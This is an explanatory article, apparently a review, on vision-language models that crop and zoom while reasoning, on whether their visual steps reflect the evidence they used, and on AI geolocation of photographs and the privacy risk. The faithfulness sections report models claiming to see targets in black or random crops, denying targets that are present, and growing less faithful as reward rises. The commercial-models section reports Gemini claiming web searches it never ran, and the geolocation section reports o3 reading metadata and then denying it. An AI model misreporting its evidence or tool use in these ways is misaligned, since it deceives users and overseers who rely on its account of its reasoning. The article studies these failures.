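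Here $A(t)$ is the tool-free accuracy at point $t$ in training, and the integrals add up the changes over the run. The share is 0 if only tool-free accuracy changes and 1 if only the gap changes. It was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL.

These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the tool, because the formula ignores the direction of a change. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it, so its 0.22 reflects a shrinking gap. The share also leaves out any advantage the tool gave before training, when Qwen3-VL averaged 53.0% without the tool and 61.2% with it. If that gap of eight points had never changed, the tool share would have been zero, even though the tool would have added eight points throughout.

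A separate control gives stronger evidence about training. Ma and colleagues repeated the training on the same questions but without the tool, then compared the final tool-free accuracy:

| Model | Before training | Trained with the tool | Trained without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |

Both models got about 15 points better at answering from the original picture, whether or not they had practised cropping. Zheng and colleagues had similarly found that a text-only version of DeepEyes came within two points of the full model on V* Bench. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) concludes from these two studies that new visual evidence can't explain the whole gain.

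The crops were still often useful. At the end of training, Qwen3-VL corrected 187 of the mistakes it had made without the tool after calling it. Two doctoral students and Gemini-3-Pro checked whether each correction followed from a sensible use of the crop, and counted it only if the human and AI judgements agreed. They accepted 174 of the 187 corrections (93%), and 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL (63%). Most of the corrections were therefore not lucky changes of answer, at least in Qwen3-VL, which had earlier practice.

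Better cropping might also have prevented some of the remaining mistakes. Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both before and after training, with and without the tool. They judged that it should have called the tool in 82 of 100 sampled cases where it hadn't. In 99 cases where it had, 52 crops showed the wrong place and 37 showed enough evidence for a person to answer.

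They studied only one tool. When they added a small bonus for correct answers that included a tool call, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool more often, which increased both the corrections and the harm.

Practice with a tool may also help in ways that last after the model stops using it. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained Mini-o3 on questions about the positions of objects in three dimensions. The model used its crop tool less and less, eventually in only about 2% of attempts, and scored 59.2%. A copy that could not use the tool scored 58.1%. Kim and colleagues compare the early crops to scaffolding. However, the two scores differ by only about one point, and both copies started from a model that had already learned to crop.

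### Zooming without Zooming

If much of the benefit is in the training, a model might learn from crops and then do without them. Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, used crops only to produce the training questions:

1. Software finds objects in a picture and cuts out small regions around them.
2. Large models write questions that the crop alone can answer. Several answers to each question then go to a vote, and the researchers keep only questions with strong agreement.
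3. Software draws a box around the region on the full picture and adds the location to the question.
4. A smaller model learns by reinforcement learning to answer from the full picture. At test time it receives neither the box nor a crop.

The large models make fewer mistakes on questions about a crop than on questions about a crowded picture, so the smaller model learns from better answers. Wei and colleagues trained three small models on 74,000 such questions.

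They used the same process, followed by human checks, to make ZoomBench. It has 845 questions about counting, text, colour, structure, material and identity, each with a full picture and a crop that contains the evidence. The difference in accuracy between the two is the "zooming gap":

| Model | Full picture | Crop | Zooming gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.9% | 63.1% | 25.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 58.1% | 73.4% | 15.3 points |
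| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1% | 72.1% | 23.0 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 59.3% | 78.3% | 19.0 points |

Training raised the small model's accuracy by 20 points on full pictures and by 10 points on crops, so about half of the improvement appeared even when the model didn't have to find the evidence. The rest suggests that it also got better at using small details in a crowded picture. After training, its accuracy was still 15 points lower on full pictures than on crops, so a well-placed crop would have helped it considerably.

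The trained model may have an advantage on ZoomBench, because its training questions and the test came from the same process. On V* Bench, which came from a different process, it scored 91.1% from a single view, compared with 90.1% for the original Qwen3-VL-8B with its official zoom tool. On HR-Bench 8K, the trained model scored 82.0% and the original 78.0%. The trained model was also about ten times as fast as models that zoom.

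The model scored higher when the researchers wrote its training questions from crops instead of full pictures. With 10,000 questions written from crops, it reached 52.9% on ZoomBench and 91.6% on V* Bench, compared with 41.0% and 84.8% with the same number written from full pictures.

Wei and colleagues trained on full-resolution images, and they acknowledge that a crop can add information when the software has shrunk the image.

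### TextCall and the missing crops

In August 2026, Shao and colleagues removed the returned images from training as well. Their method, TextCall, keeps the model's reasoning and its crop command but replaces the returned crop with a short note that the software has skipped the image output. The original picture stays in the context.

They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples from DeepEyesV2, one with the returned images and one with the note. The last column averages six tests of visual detail, spatial relations and general understanding:

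| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* Bench | Six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with returned images | 78.5% | 69.8% |
| Trained with TextCall | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Untrained, with tools | 62.8% | 60.8% |

The two trained models' scores on V* Bench differ by one question, and TextCall is 1.4 points ahead on average. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is its text, which states where to look and what to look for, and that the returned image is mostly redundant.

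The scores support a narrower conclusion, that this stage of training mainly taught the models to use tools without losing as much accuracy. Neither trained model did as well as the untrained model answering directly, on V* Bench or on average, so there was no gain over direct answering to attribute to either the crops or the text. If the crops contributed little to the first model, removing them would lower its accuracy only slightly, and both models could still answer from the original picture.

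Two of Shao and colleagues' controls make the role of the text less certain. In a smaller experiment with 9,500 examples, they emptied the reasoning and the code, leaving only the conversation turns. This model scored 79.1% on V* Bench, compared with 77.0% with the full text, but its average over three tests was lower. They attribute the high score to the strength of the base model, but the same explanation could apply to TextCall.

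In the other control, Shao and colleagues shuffled the coordinates between training examples, so the commands pointed to meaningless places. Averaged over four tests, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.6% with shuffled coordinates and 78.3% with correct ones. If the commands helped by giving the model the right location, shuffling should have lowered the score. They suggest the command works as a cue to pick a region before going on. They ran this test with direct answers, so it doesn't show how a wrong location would affect a model while it is using the tool.

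They also tested Gemini-3-Flash on 1,000 of the training questions. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the original picture, 73.1% with the text of the reasoning and crop command but no picture, and 79.4% with both the picture and the text. The text clearly carries information, but the model that wrote it had seen the picture and may have described it. The test never gave Gemini the crop, so it can't show that the text replaces one.

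Reinforcement learning could have given a better comparison, but the model that received images back from its tool stopped calling the tool within 300 steps. The TextCall model also stopped at around step 200, but resumed by step 400. It scored 81.7% on V* Bench, getting two more questions right than the untrained model did when answering directly. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to current training data and tests, and note that they used one main model, one set of examples and one run.

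### Tasks that would need the returned image

A convincing test of TextCall would use pictures in which the first view lacks the evidence needed to answer the question. Most current tests don't guarantee this. The model receives many V* Bench pictures at full size, and it can often guess the answer from the scene.

ViRA-Bench deals with both problems. In a 1 MP view, the object is at most 13 pixels long, less than half the width of one of Qwen3.5's visual tokens. The photographs come in sets of three, and a model that gives the same answer to all three can't solve the set. At that resolution, Qwen3.5-9B solved 2.2% of the sets without a tool and 26.2% with one. Lin and colleagues also photographed 78 sets with real objects, to check that models weren't picking up traces of the editing. On those sets, the scores were 0% without a tool and 16.7% with one.

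Researchers could train one model with crops and another with TextCall's note, then compare them on these photographs. With the same small first view, the model can't learn from the text of a crop command whether the woman is holding a phone or a remote if no earlier step has shown it. If the two models still scored the same, that would be strong evidence for Shao and colleagues' explanation. Small writing would also be a good test, because Ge and colleagues found that it needed new pixels more often than objects did.

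Shao and colleagues propose tasks in which the evidence is hard to put into words, such as small differences between two technical drawings, or the shape of an object after folding or rotation. A crop could help with the drawings, but the folding and rotation tasks would need a generated picture and so would test a different kind of returned image.

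## Whether the visual steps reflect the evidence the model used

In the MED study, crops corrected many of a model's mistakes. Even so, a crop can have nothing to do with a particular answer. Someone who finds a picture of a street sign between a question and its answer will naturally assume that the model read the sign there. Researchers call reasoning faithful if its visible steps reflect the evidence that determined the answer. To check this, they have to find out three things:

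- whether the crop contains the evidence
- whether the text describes the crop correctly
- whether the answer depends on the crop

A correct answer doesn't show whether the visual steps reflect the evidence the model used. In one example, Zhao and colleagues, who developed a cropping model called FaithTWI, replaced the crops that DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner had requested with a random part of the picture or a plain black image. Both models still wrote that they could see the target. A third model, CodeV, cropped the right place but wrote that the target wasn't there, then zoomed in again. All three models gave the correct answer, "Mickey Mouse".

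### What the crops contain

Zhao and colleagues had people check a sample of the models' first crops on V* Bench. The checkers found the target in 66% of DeepEyes's crops, 52% of Pixel Reasoner's and 68% of CodeV's.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, used GPT-4o to make two stricter checks. A crop is relevant if it supports everything in the model's answer. It is sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crop and its coordinates, without the rest of the picture. If a model made several crops, GPT-4o received them together. These are the results for attempts with at least one crop, in per cent:

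| Model and test | Correct answers | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | 89.0 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Pixel Reasoner, V* Bench | 87.4 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | 70.8 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| Pixel Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | 73.7 | 21.9 | 34.0 |

DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner were both right far more often than their crops could explain. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, are not the main reason for this gap. On V* Bench, GPT-4o agreed with human labels about 90% of the time on both measures, and sufficiency based on the human labels was 56.5% for DeepEyes and 43.7% for Pixel Reasoner.

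However, a crop that is insufficient on its own can still reflect evidence the model used. DeepEyes's crops were sufficient for 85% of V* Bench's attribute questions but only 19% of those about relative position. The crops covered less than 1% of the picture on average, so they often showed only one of the two objects being compared. The model could still see the whole picture and may have combined it with the crop.

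### What the text says about them

To test the descriptions, Zhao and colleagues let each model work on a V* Bench question until it requested its first crop. They then gave it a crop centred on the target, a random crop without the target, or a plain grey or black image. A language model read the next passage of reasoning and recorded whether the model being tested said the target was visible.

| Model | Denied a target that was there | Reported a target missing from a random crop | Reported a target in a black image | Right about the target |
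|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 55.2% |
| FaithTWI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 94.5% |

The last column combines equal numbers of crops with the target and random crops. A model that always reported the target would score 50%. DeepEyes tends to report the target and scores close to that, so you can tell almost nothing from its text about what is in the crop. CodeV tends to report that the target is missing, and does little better.

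The models' next steps fit this pattern. After a crop of the wrong region, DeepEyes continued as if the target were there in 91% of cases and Pixel Reasoner in 85%. CodeV zoomed in again in 76% of cases, but this may not be a sign of careful checking, because it also usually denied that the target was there when its crop did contain it.

Four people labelled 672 of these responses without knowing which model had written each one. The automatic judge agreed with their labels 95.6% of the time on the replaced images. It was much less reliable at deciding whether a model's own crop showed the target, which may be only partly visible.

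DeepEyes became less faithful to its crops as it became more accurate during training. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training, the model initially reported seeing the target in 52% of the crops that missed it. By the end, it did so in all of them. They suspect that many training questions could be answered without a crop, in which case the model could earn the reward regardless of what it wrote about the crop.

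Models that reason only in text can also reach right answers through wrong descriptions. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, studied four such models with 7 billion parameters. They had Claude 4 Sonnet separate the sentences that describe the picture from those that draw conclusions, and then check the descriptions against the picture. The share of descriptions that are wrong is the unfaithful perception rate:

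$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{wrong descriptions}}{\text{all descriptions}}$$

ThinkLite-VL, one of the four, had a rate of 8.4% on MMVP, the test of small visual differences. In some published examples, the model described something that wasn't in the picture and still chose the right answer. In another, it described the picture correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. So neither a low rate nor accurate answers guarantees the other.

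### Swapping the crops

A counterfactual test changes one step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with one from a different part of the picture, with an IoU of less than 0.1 with the original box. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the reasoning text, for instance by changing a colour to one of the wrong options. The model then answered from the altered reasoning.

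They report the effect of each change on accuracy:

$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before} = I - C$$

Here $I$ is the share of questions whose answers go from wrong to right, and $C$ is the share that go from right to wrong. If 5% improve and 6% get worse, the effect is only −1 percentage point, although 11% of the answers changed from right to wrong or back. The effects in percentage points were:

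| Model and test | Wrong crops | Mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | −1.0 | −13.1 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −0.8 | −13.3 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | +0.1 | −9.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner, V* Bench | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| Pixel Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −0.6 | −3.2 |

Wrong crops had no statistically significant effects, while all six effects of mistakes in the text were significant. Replacing the crops with random noise also made little difference.

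The two columns aren't quite comparable, because GPT-4o's mistake points the model to a particular wrong answer, while a crop of the wrong place usually just lacks the right answer. The large effect of the text therefore doesn't prove that text matters ten times as much as images.

The small effect of the crops also has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a street sign is readable in both the whole picture and the crop. The model may normally read the sign from the crop, but if the crop is missing, it can read the sign from the whole picture and give the same answer. The test therefore shows that the model didn't need the crop, but not which copy of the sign it used when it had both.

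There is more direct evidence for DeepEyes. Zhao and colleagues found that it stated or clearly implied an answer before its first crop on 88.0% of V* Bench questions. Its final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases, so its answer before the crop matched its final answer on 83.7% of all questions. For example, when asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green, chose the option "green" and only then zoomed in. The text often already contained the answer, which may also help explain why mistakes in the text did so much damage.

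A model that keeps its answer after a crop isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the crop can confirm a correct first answer. But DeepEyes reported seeing the target in almost any image, so its crops were a poor check. There are exceptions, such as the green awning that it called blue after a bad crop.

Early answers can't explain the other two models' behaviour, because Pixel Reasoner answered before the first crop on only 22% of questions and CodeV on only 8%.

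### When a false picture changes the answer

The See2Think experiments provide evidence on the other side. Yan and colleagues also tested their four larger models with false pictures. An outside image editor, which carried out the models' requests for highlights, lines and other edits, secretly altered something important to the question while keeping the picture natural-looking. The table compares accuracy with ordinary and altered pictures, in per cent:

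| Model | All questions, ordinary | All questions, altered | 3D scenes, ordinary | 3D scenes, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.2 | 53.9 | 77.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.7 | 34.8 | 57.0 | 40.0 |

Average accuracy fell by nearly 14 points on the computer-generated 3D scenes, but by less than half a point on diagrams and real-world pictures. On the latter two, Qwen3-VL-32B did slightly better with the altered versions.

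In the 3D scenes, the models often had to find one object among many and count or compare others relative to it. A mark on the wrong object can change the calculation. In one example, o3's count rose from two to five after the editor altered the marks.

Altering the pictures changed between 33% and 54% of each model's answers, far more than the changes in accuracy suggest. Some answers would also differ between two ordinary runs, so the alterations may not have caused all of these changes.

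The image editor didn't always follow its instructions. People checked 120 altered pictures against five criteria, including whether the alteration was really wrong and whether it could affect the answer. Only 68 met all five. In those 68 cases, accuracy fell from 42.6% to 33.8%, a difference of six questions. The sample is small, but this suggests that well-made alterations reduce accuracy more than the overall averages show.

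A separate judge, GPT-5.4, rated whether each model's later reasoning used the returned picture. In 3D scenes, these ratings helped predict how much the picture mattered. Altering the picture lowered accuracy by 3.5 points where the judge had found no use of it, and by 15.5 points where the judge had found clear use. On diagrams and real-world pictures, the ratings were a poor guide to how much the picture mattered.

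These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. A crop of the wrong place gives the model little reason to change its answer, while an altered picture gives it false evidence. A highlight also shows which object the model has chosen, which the original picture doesn't. False pictures can mislead a model even if it gains nothing overall from true ones, as happened with every model here except o3.

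### Rewarding sufficient and small crops

Liu and colleagues blame the rewards used to train DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, which encourage a crop without checking what it shows. Their own reward, SCCM (short for Sufficient-Component Cause Model), adds a bonus for useful crops:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, s\, m, \qquad m = \frac{\bar n}{n}$$

The value $s$ is 1 if a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The crops contain $n$ visual tokens, and $\bar n$ is the average of $n$ over all rollouts on the same question. The ratio $m$ can't exceed 2, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

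Suppose four rollouts crop a street sign, using 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 tokens, an average of 1,000. If the 400-token crop cuts off half the sign, $s$ is 0 and that rollout gets no bonus. The 800-token crop shows the whole sign and gets a bonus of 0.5 × 1.25 ≈ 0.63, while the 1,600-token crop gets only 0.31.

Without the size term, the model learned to select the entire picture as its crop, usually twice. With both terms, crops were sufficient on 75.9% of V* Bench questions. Training from the same starting point with rewards for only the answer and format gave 28.8%, and adding Pixel Reasoner's curiosity bonus gave 7.9%.

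The SCCM model also scored 91.1% on V* Bench, compared with 85.9% for Pixel Reasoner and 89.0% for DeepEyes. But on HR-Bench 4K it scored 72.5%, nearly four points below DeepEyes. Small crops suit questions about one object better than those about several. On HR-Bench 8K, the crops were sufficient for 65% of single-object questions but only 24% of multi-object questions. Training also takes more compute, because a model with 72 billion parameters has to assess the crops.

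Improving the crops made the answers only slightly more dependent on them. When Liu and colleagues swapped the SCCM model's crops for wrong ones, its accuracy on V* Bench fell by 3.7 points, or seven questions. The drops on the two HR-Bench tests weren't statistically significant. The reward checks whether another model could answer from the crop, but doesn't require the trained model to do so.

### Rewarding the right region

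CodeV's developers trained it on 333,000 worked examples, then rewarded it for zooming into the correct region. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, its crops contained the target about as often as DeepEyes's did, but when a crop contained the target, CodeV usually denied seeing it. A reward for location doesn't check what the model writes after the crop, so the model can still misreport what a correct crop shows.

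CodeV still gained a little from its tool, scoring 80.6% on V* Bench with it and 77.7% without it. Its crops may therefore help with some answers even though its descriptions of them are unreliable.

### Choosing questions that need a crop

Zhao and colleagues tried to make the crop necessary during training. They used software to find objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels in large photographs, and had a language model write questions about their details. At each step of training, they kept a question only if the correct crop $V^+$ improved the model's accuracy by at least a set amount $\delta$:

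$$\text{acc}(I, V^+, q) - \text{acc}(I, q) \ge \delta$$

Here $I$ is the whole picture and $q$ is the question. If the model answers correctly in three of ten attempts from the whole picture and eight of ten with the crop, the gain is 0.5. If it answers a question about a large red bus correctly nine times out of ten with or without the crop, the gain is zero, so the question is left out. As the model improves, questions that once needed a crop are left out too. Only 23% of the questions that the software checked passed.

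The software hid the evidence in about 7.5% of the training questions, leaving them with no answer. To keep the model from treating any sign of editing as a clue, the software made the same edits to irrelevant parts of other pictures. FaithTWI also got a small bonus for answering correctly without a crop if it could already do so reliably.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

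| Version of FaithTWI | Right about the target | HR-Bench 8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 77.3% |
| Without the bonus for answering directly | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Without the bonus or the choice of questions | 91.9% | 71.9% |
| Without unanswerable questions | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| Without worked examples | 51.9% | 73.3% |

The worked examples made by far the largest difference to the descriptions, although there were only 1,000 of them and Zhao and colleagues emphasise the choice of questions. In the examples with a crop, the text first describes the returned image and then states whether the target is fully, partly or not visible, which is almost exactly what the audit measures. Without the worked examples, the model reported the target in 96% of the random crops that missed it, even though it had trained on questions that needed a crop.

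The choice of questions had more effect on accuracy and on whether the model kept using its tool. When the researchers no longer selected the questions but kept the bonus for direct answers, the model almost stopped cropping within 24 training steps.

FaithTWI's answers depend more on its crops than DeepEyes's answers do. On HR-Bench 8K, FaithTWI scored 77.3% with its cropping tool and 71.5% without it, while DeepEyes gained only 1.4 points from its tool. But FaithTWI is somewhat more likely than DeepEyes to miss a target that is present. Its training method also requires the location of the evidence in every training picture, which is easier to provide for a question about a small object than for one about a whole scene.

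### Correcting the text

Another repair works on the descriptions without any training. Uppaal and colleagues had a second model check the reasoning sentence by sentence. If it found a description that didn't match the picture, the first model rewrote that sentence and continued from there. On MMVP, this gave the following results for ThinkLite-VL:

| Model that checks the descriptions | Wrong descriptions | Correct answers |
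|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, the descriptions improved but the answers got worse. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may overstate how well it did, because another Claude model labelled which descriptions were wrong, and the two may miss the same errors. ThinkLite-VL did poorly at checking its own descriptions. The method therefore depends on a stronger model, which could perhaps have answered the question directly.

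### Commercial models and hidden reasoning

In the experiments on open models, researchers have a record of every crop, but users of commercial models often have only the text. *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) tested reasoning models on new questions, including some based on 281 new images, and used a language model to check their reasoning for claims about tools they hadn't used. Gemini models regularly described web searches and reverse image searches that hadn't taken place.

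The clearest figures come from a set of 39 factual questions without pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output included claims of having searched the web in 40% of attempts, although the team hadn't switched search on. When the answer was wrong, the team checked the reported findings and concluded that most were made up. The figure for a preview of the newer Gemini 3 Pro was 10%.

The team also looked for claims about image processing, which are harder to interpret. "Zooming in on the sign" may refer to a real crop, or it may only introduce a description of the sign. A reader can't tell which without the returned image or a log of the tool call. The Gemini models provided only summaries of their reasoning, so the wording may have come from the summary.

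Summaries of a model's reasoning rule out some of the tests that researchers use on open models. A summary can leave out an answer that the model reached before its first crop, so outsiders can't reliably measure how often commercial models answer this early, as DeepEyes did on 83.7% of questions. ChatGPT users also can't replace a crop with a black image, because OpenAI's software makes the crops.

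Developers who supply their own zoom tool through an API can, for example, return the wrong crop to Claude and see whether its final answer changes. If the answer changes, the crop affected it. If not, Claude may have ignored the crop, or noticed the mistake and gone back to the original image. Only Claude's full reasoning could help distinguish these two cases, and it might not accurately reflect how Claude reached its answer.

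Some commercial models seem to rely on their tools. Claude, for example, succeeded with closely spaced chart lines once it could zoom, though the extra steps may also have helped. Yan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, o3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with false pictures, but the models were following a prompted procedure with an outside image editor. They may treat crops from their own built-in tools quite differently. The most detailed findings of unfaithful cropping come from DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Nobody outside the companies can yet run the same audit on the largest commercial systems.

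## Locating photographs and the consequences for privacy

Within days of o3's release in April 2025, ChatGPT users were uploading photographs and asking where they were taken. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) compares the results to GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Street View scene.

In one of the more careful early tests, described in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gave o3 a photograph from a bar in El Granada, a small town in California. It showed a bit of road, an ordinary house, two parked vehicles and some hills. Over nearly seven minutes, o3 made about 25 crops, including several of a number plate that was hard to read at first. In its answer, it cited the plate's Californian design, the poppies, an olive tree, the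 low pastel cottages and the hills, though these may not be the clues that determined the answer. Its first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles (320 km) away, and its second was El Granada.

A photo file often contains the coordinates where the photo was taken, and ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, so Willison switched off ChatGPT's memory and repeated the test with a screenshot, which leaves out the original file's metadata. o3 guessed just as well. But Willison later discovered that o3 also received the user's rough location, Half Moon Bay, which is right next to El Granada. This may have helped it make the correct second guess. o3 still gave convincing answers for photographs without metadata from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, thousands of miles from the user. Another user reported that o3 had, in one case, read a file's metadata and then denied doing so.

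The trend soon raised fears of doxxing, or publishing someone's private details, such as their address. OpenAI responded that it trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and acts when it finds abuse, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* (2025). The article also notes that GPT-4o, an older model that couldn't crop or zoom as it reasoned, gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not.

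The ability to locate photographs was not entirely new. When OpenAI released GPT-4 Vision in 2023, it played down privacy concerns by saying the model could recognise little more than cities and famous monuments. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested models of this kind and disagreed. They found that the models were among the best available at locating photographs, even without special training.

### Clues and distances

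In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) built a specialised model for locating Street View scenes. They mapped which parts of a picture influenced the model and found that it relied on plants, road markings, utility poles and signs. Professional GeoGuessr players use the same clues, though nobody had trained the model to use them.

PIGEON's predictions were least certain for scenes that offer few clues to their location: tunnels, open water, forests, interiors, stadiums and dark places. Its median error was below 10 km in the most densely populated fifth of the test locations, compared with 44 km overall. PIGEOTTO, a related model for ordinary photographs, doesn't always need a landmark. It placed a picture of someone drinking from a red cup within 13 km of the right spot and a close-up of leaves within 671 km.

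Researchers measure the error as the distance along the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location:

$$d = 2r\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\phi_2-\phi_1}{2}+\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}}$$

Here $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the latitudes of the two points, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are their longitudes, and $r$ is the Earth's radius. The cosines account for the way lines of longitude converge towards the poles. One degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator but only 56 km at 60 degrees north.

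A few guesses on the wrong continent can account for most of the average error, so researchers usually report the median error or the share of guesses within certain distances of the true location. PIGEON's average error was 252 km, nearly six times its median.

GeoGuessr instead converts each distance into a score of up to 5,000 points. Haas and colleagues worked out the approximate formula for the world map from game results:

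$$\text{score} = 5000\,e^{-d/1492.7}$$

| Error | Roughly the right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | street | 4,997 |
| 25 km | city | 4,917 |
| 200 km | region | 4,373 |
| 750 km | country | 3,025 |
| 2,500 km | continent | 937 |

By this formula, o3's guess of Cambria would have scored about 4,030 points. Cutting an error from 500 km to 50 km adds 1,258 points, but cutting it from 5 km to 500 m adds only 15. The second improvement matters far more to someone trying to find a particular house, so a high score is a poor measure of the danger to an individual.

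### PIGEON against human players

PIGEON divides the world into 2,203 areas and calculates a probability for each. The areas mostly follow political boundaries, because road signs and markings often change there. During training, areas near the correct one also receive some credit:

$$y_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i - d_{\text{true}}}{75}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance in kilometres from the photograph's true location to the centre of area $i$, and $d_{\text{true}}$ is the distance to the centre of the correct area. A neighbouring area whose centre is 75 km farther away than the correct one's has a target of 0.37 instead of 1. The model can therefore learn that, for a street in northern France, guessing Belgium is a smaller error than guessing Brazil. Finally, the software compares the picture with training pictures from the most likely areas and picks the closest match.

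PIGEON was tested on 5,000 Street View locations, with four pictures of each, one for every direction. It named the right country 92% of the time and placed 40.4% of the locations within 25 km of their true position, but 5.4% within 1 km. In a simpler version of the model, using one picture instead of four raised the median error from 61 to 131 km.

Haas and colleagues also entered PIGEON in 458 GeoGuessr matches against people who didn't know they were playing a program. Its typical error was smaller than that of players in the top 0.01%, even though the human players could move around the scene. It then won all six games against one of the world's best professionals.

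### Anthropic's test without tools

General-purpose models have since become good at this task too. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* reported a test with 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Anthropic spread the sample across the continents and removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no metadata, search or tools, so they couldn't zoom in.

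| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed far more photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. It would therefore be the greater threat to someone's privacy, and anyone can download its weights.

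Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' advantage to better vision and more knowledge of the world. One photograph showed a pub called the Stag's Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. A better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand misled Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which answered Melbourne and Wellington respectively.

Flickr's photographs have been public for years, so the models' training data may have included some of them with their locations. To check for this, Anthropic also tested the models on pictures from after that data ended, and the results were similar.

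Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs. The comparison with humans is weak because nobody asked people to locate the same pictures. Anthropic took its human figures from PIGEON's GeoGuessr matches, in which the median error was 151 km for the top 0.01% of players and 174 km for the next division. Those players saw Street View scenes instead of Flickr photographs. Being able to look and move around helped them, but they played against the clock, and the rounds became harder as a match went on.

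Median errors also depend heavily on the choice of pictures. PIGEOTTO's median error was 147 km on one set of Flickr photographs, 383 km on another and 415 km on a set of Street View pictures. The difference between the two Flickr sets is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and the best players, so the comparison doesn't show which is better.

### Unpublished photographs and championship rounds

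Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists who often need to work out where a picture was taken, responded with its own test. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) used 52 photographs that had never appeared on the internet, so no model could have memorised them. Each model had to give a single pair of coordinates.

The best models, which included Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, placed more than half of the 52 photographs within 25 km of where they were taken. Several models placed at least ten (19%) within 1 km, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time. Each photograph changes a model's score by nearly two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

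Postma and Ramalho used the GeoGuessr score to judge whether a model could find the general area. They added a logarithmic score to measure accuracy over the last few kilometres. On that score, reducing the error from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as reducing it from 500 km to 50 km.

The best model for locating photographs has changed often. In Bellingcat's August 2025 test, Google's AI Mode beat the previous winner, OpenAI's o4-mini-high.

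*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the human finalists on 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. The models could turn, zoom and move through the Street View scenes for up to 40 steps. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 km. The finalists averaged 4,770 points, or 70 km.

This comparison is also uneven. The human figure uses the better of two players' guesses in each round, and the players placed their guesses on a map while the models had to state coordinates. On the other hand, the players had only one minute per round. The models lost many points by not answering, either because they ran out of steps or because they said they didn't know. Opus 4.8 did better when it couldn't move, scoring 4,646 points, which is equivalent to an error of about 110 km. The test didn't include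 the Mythos models.

### What zooming and searching add

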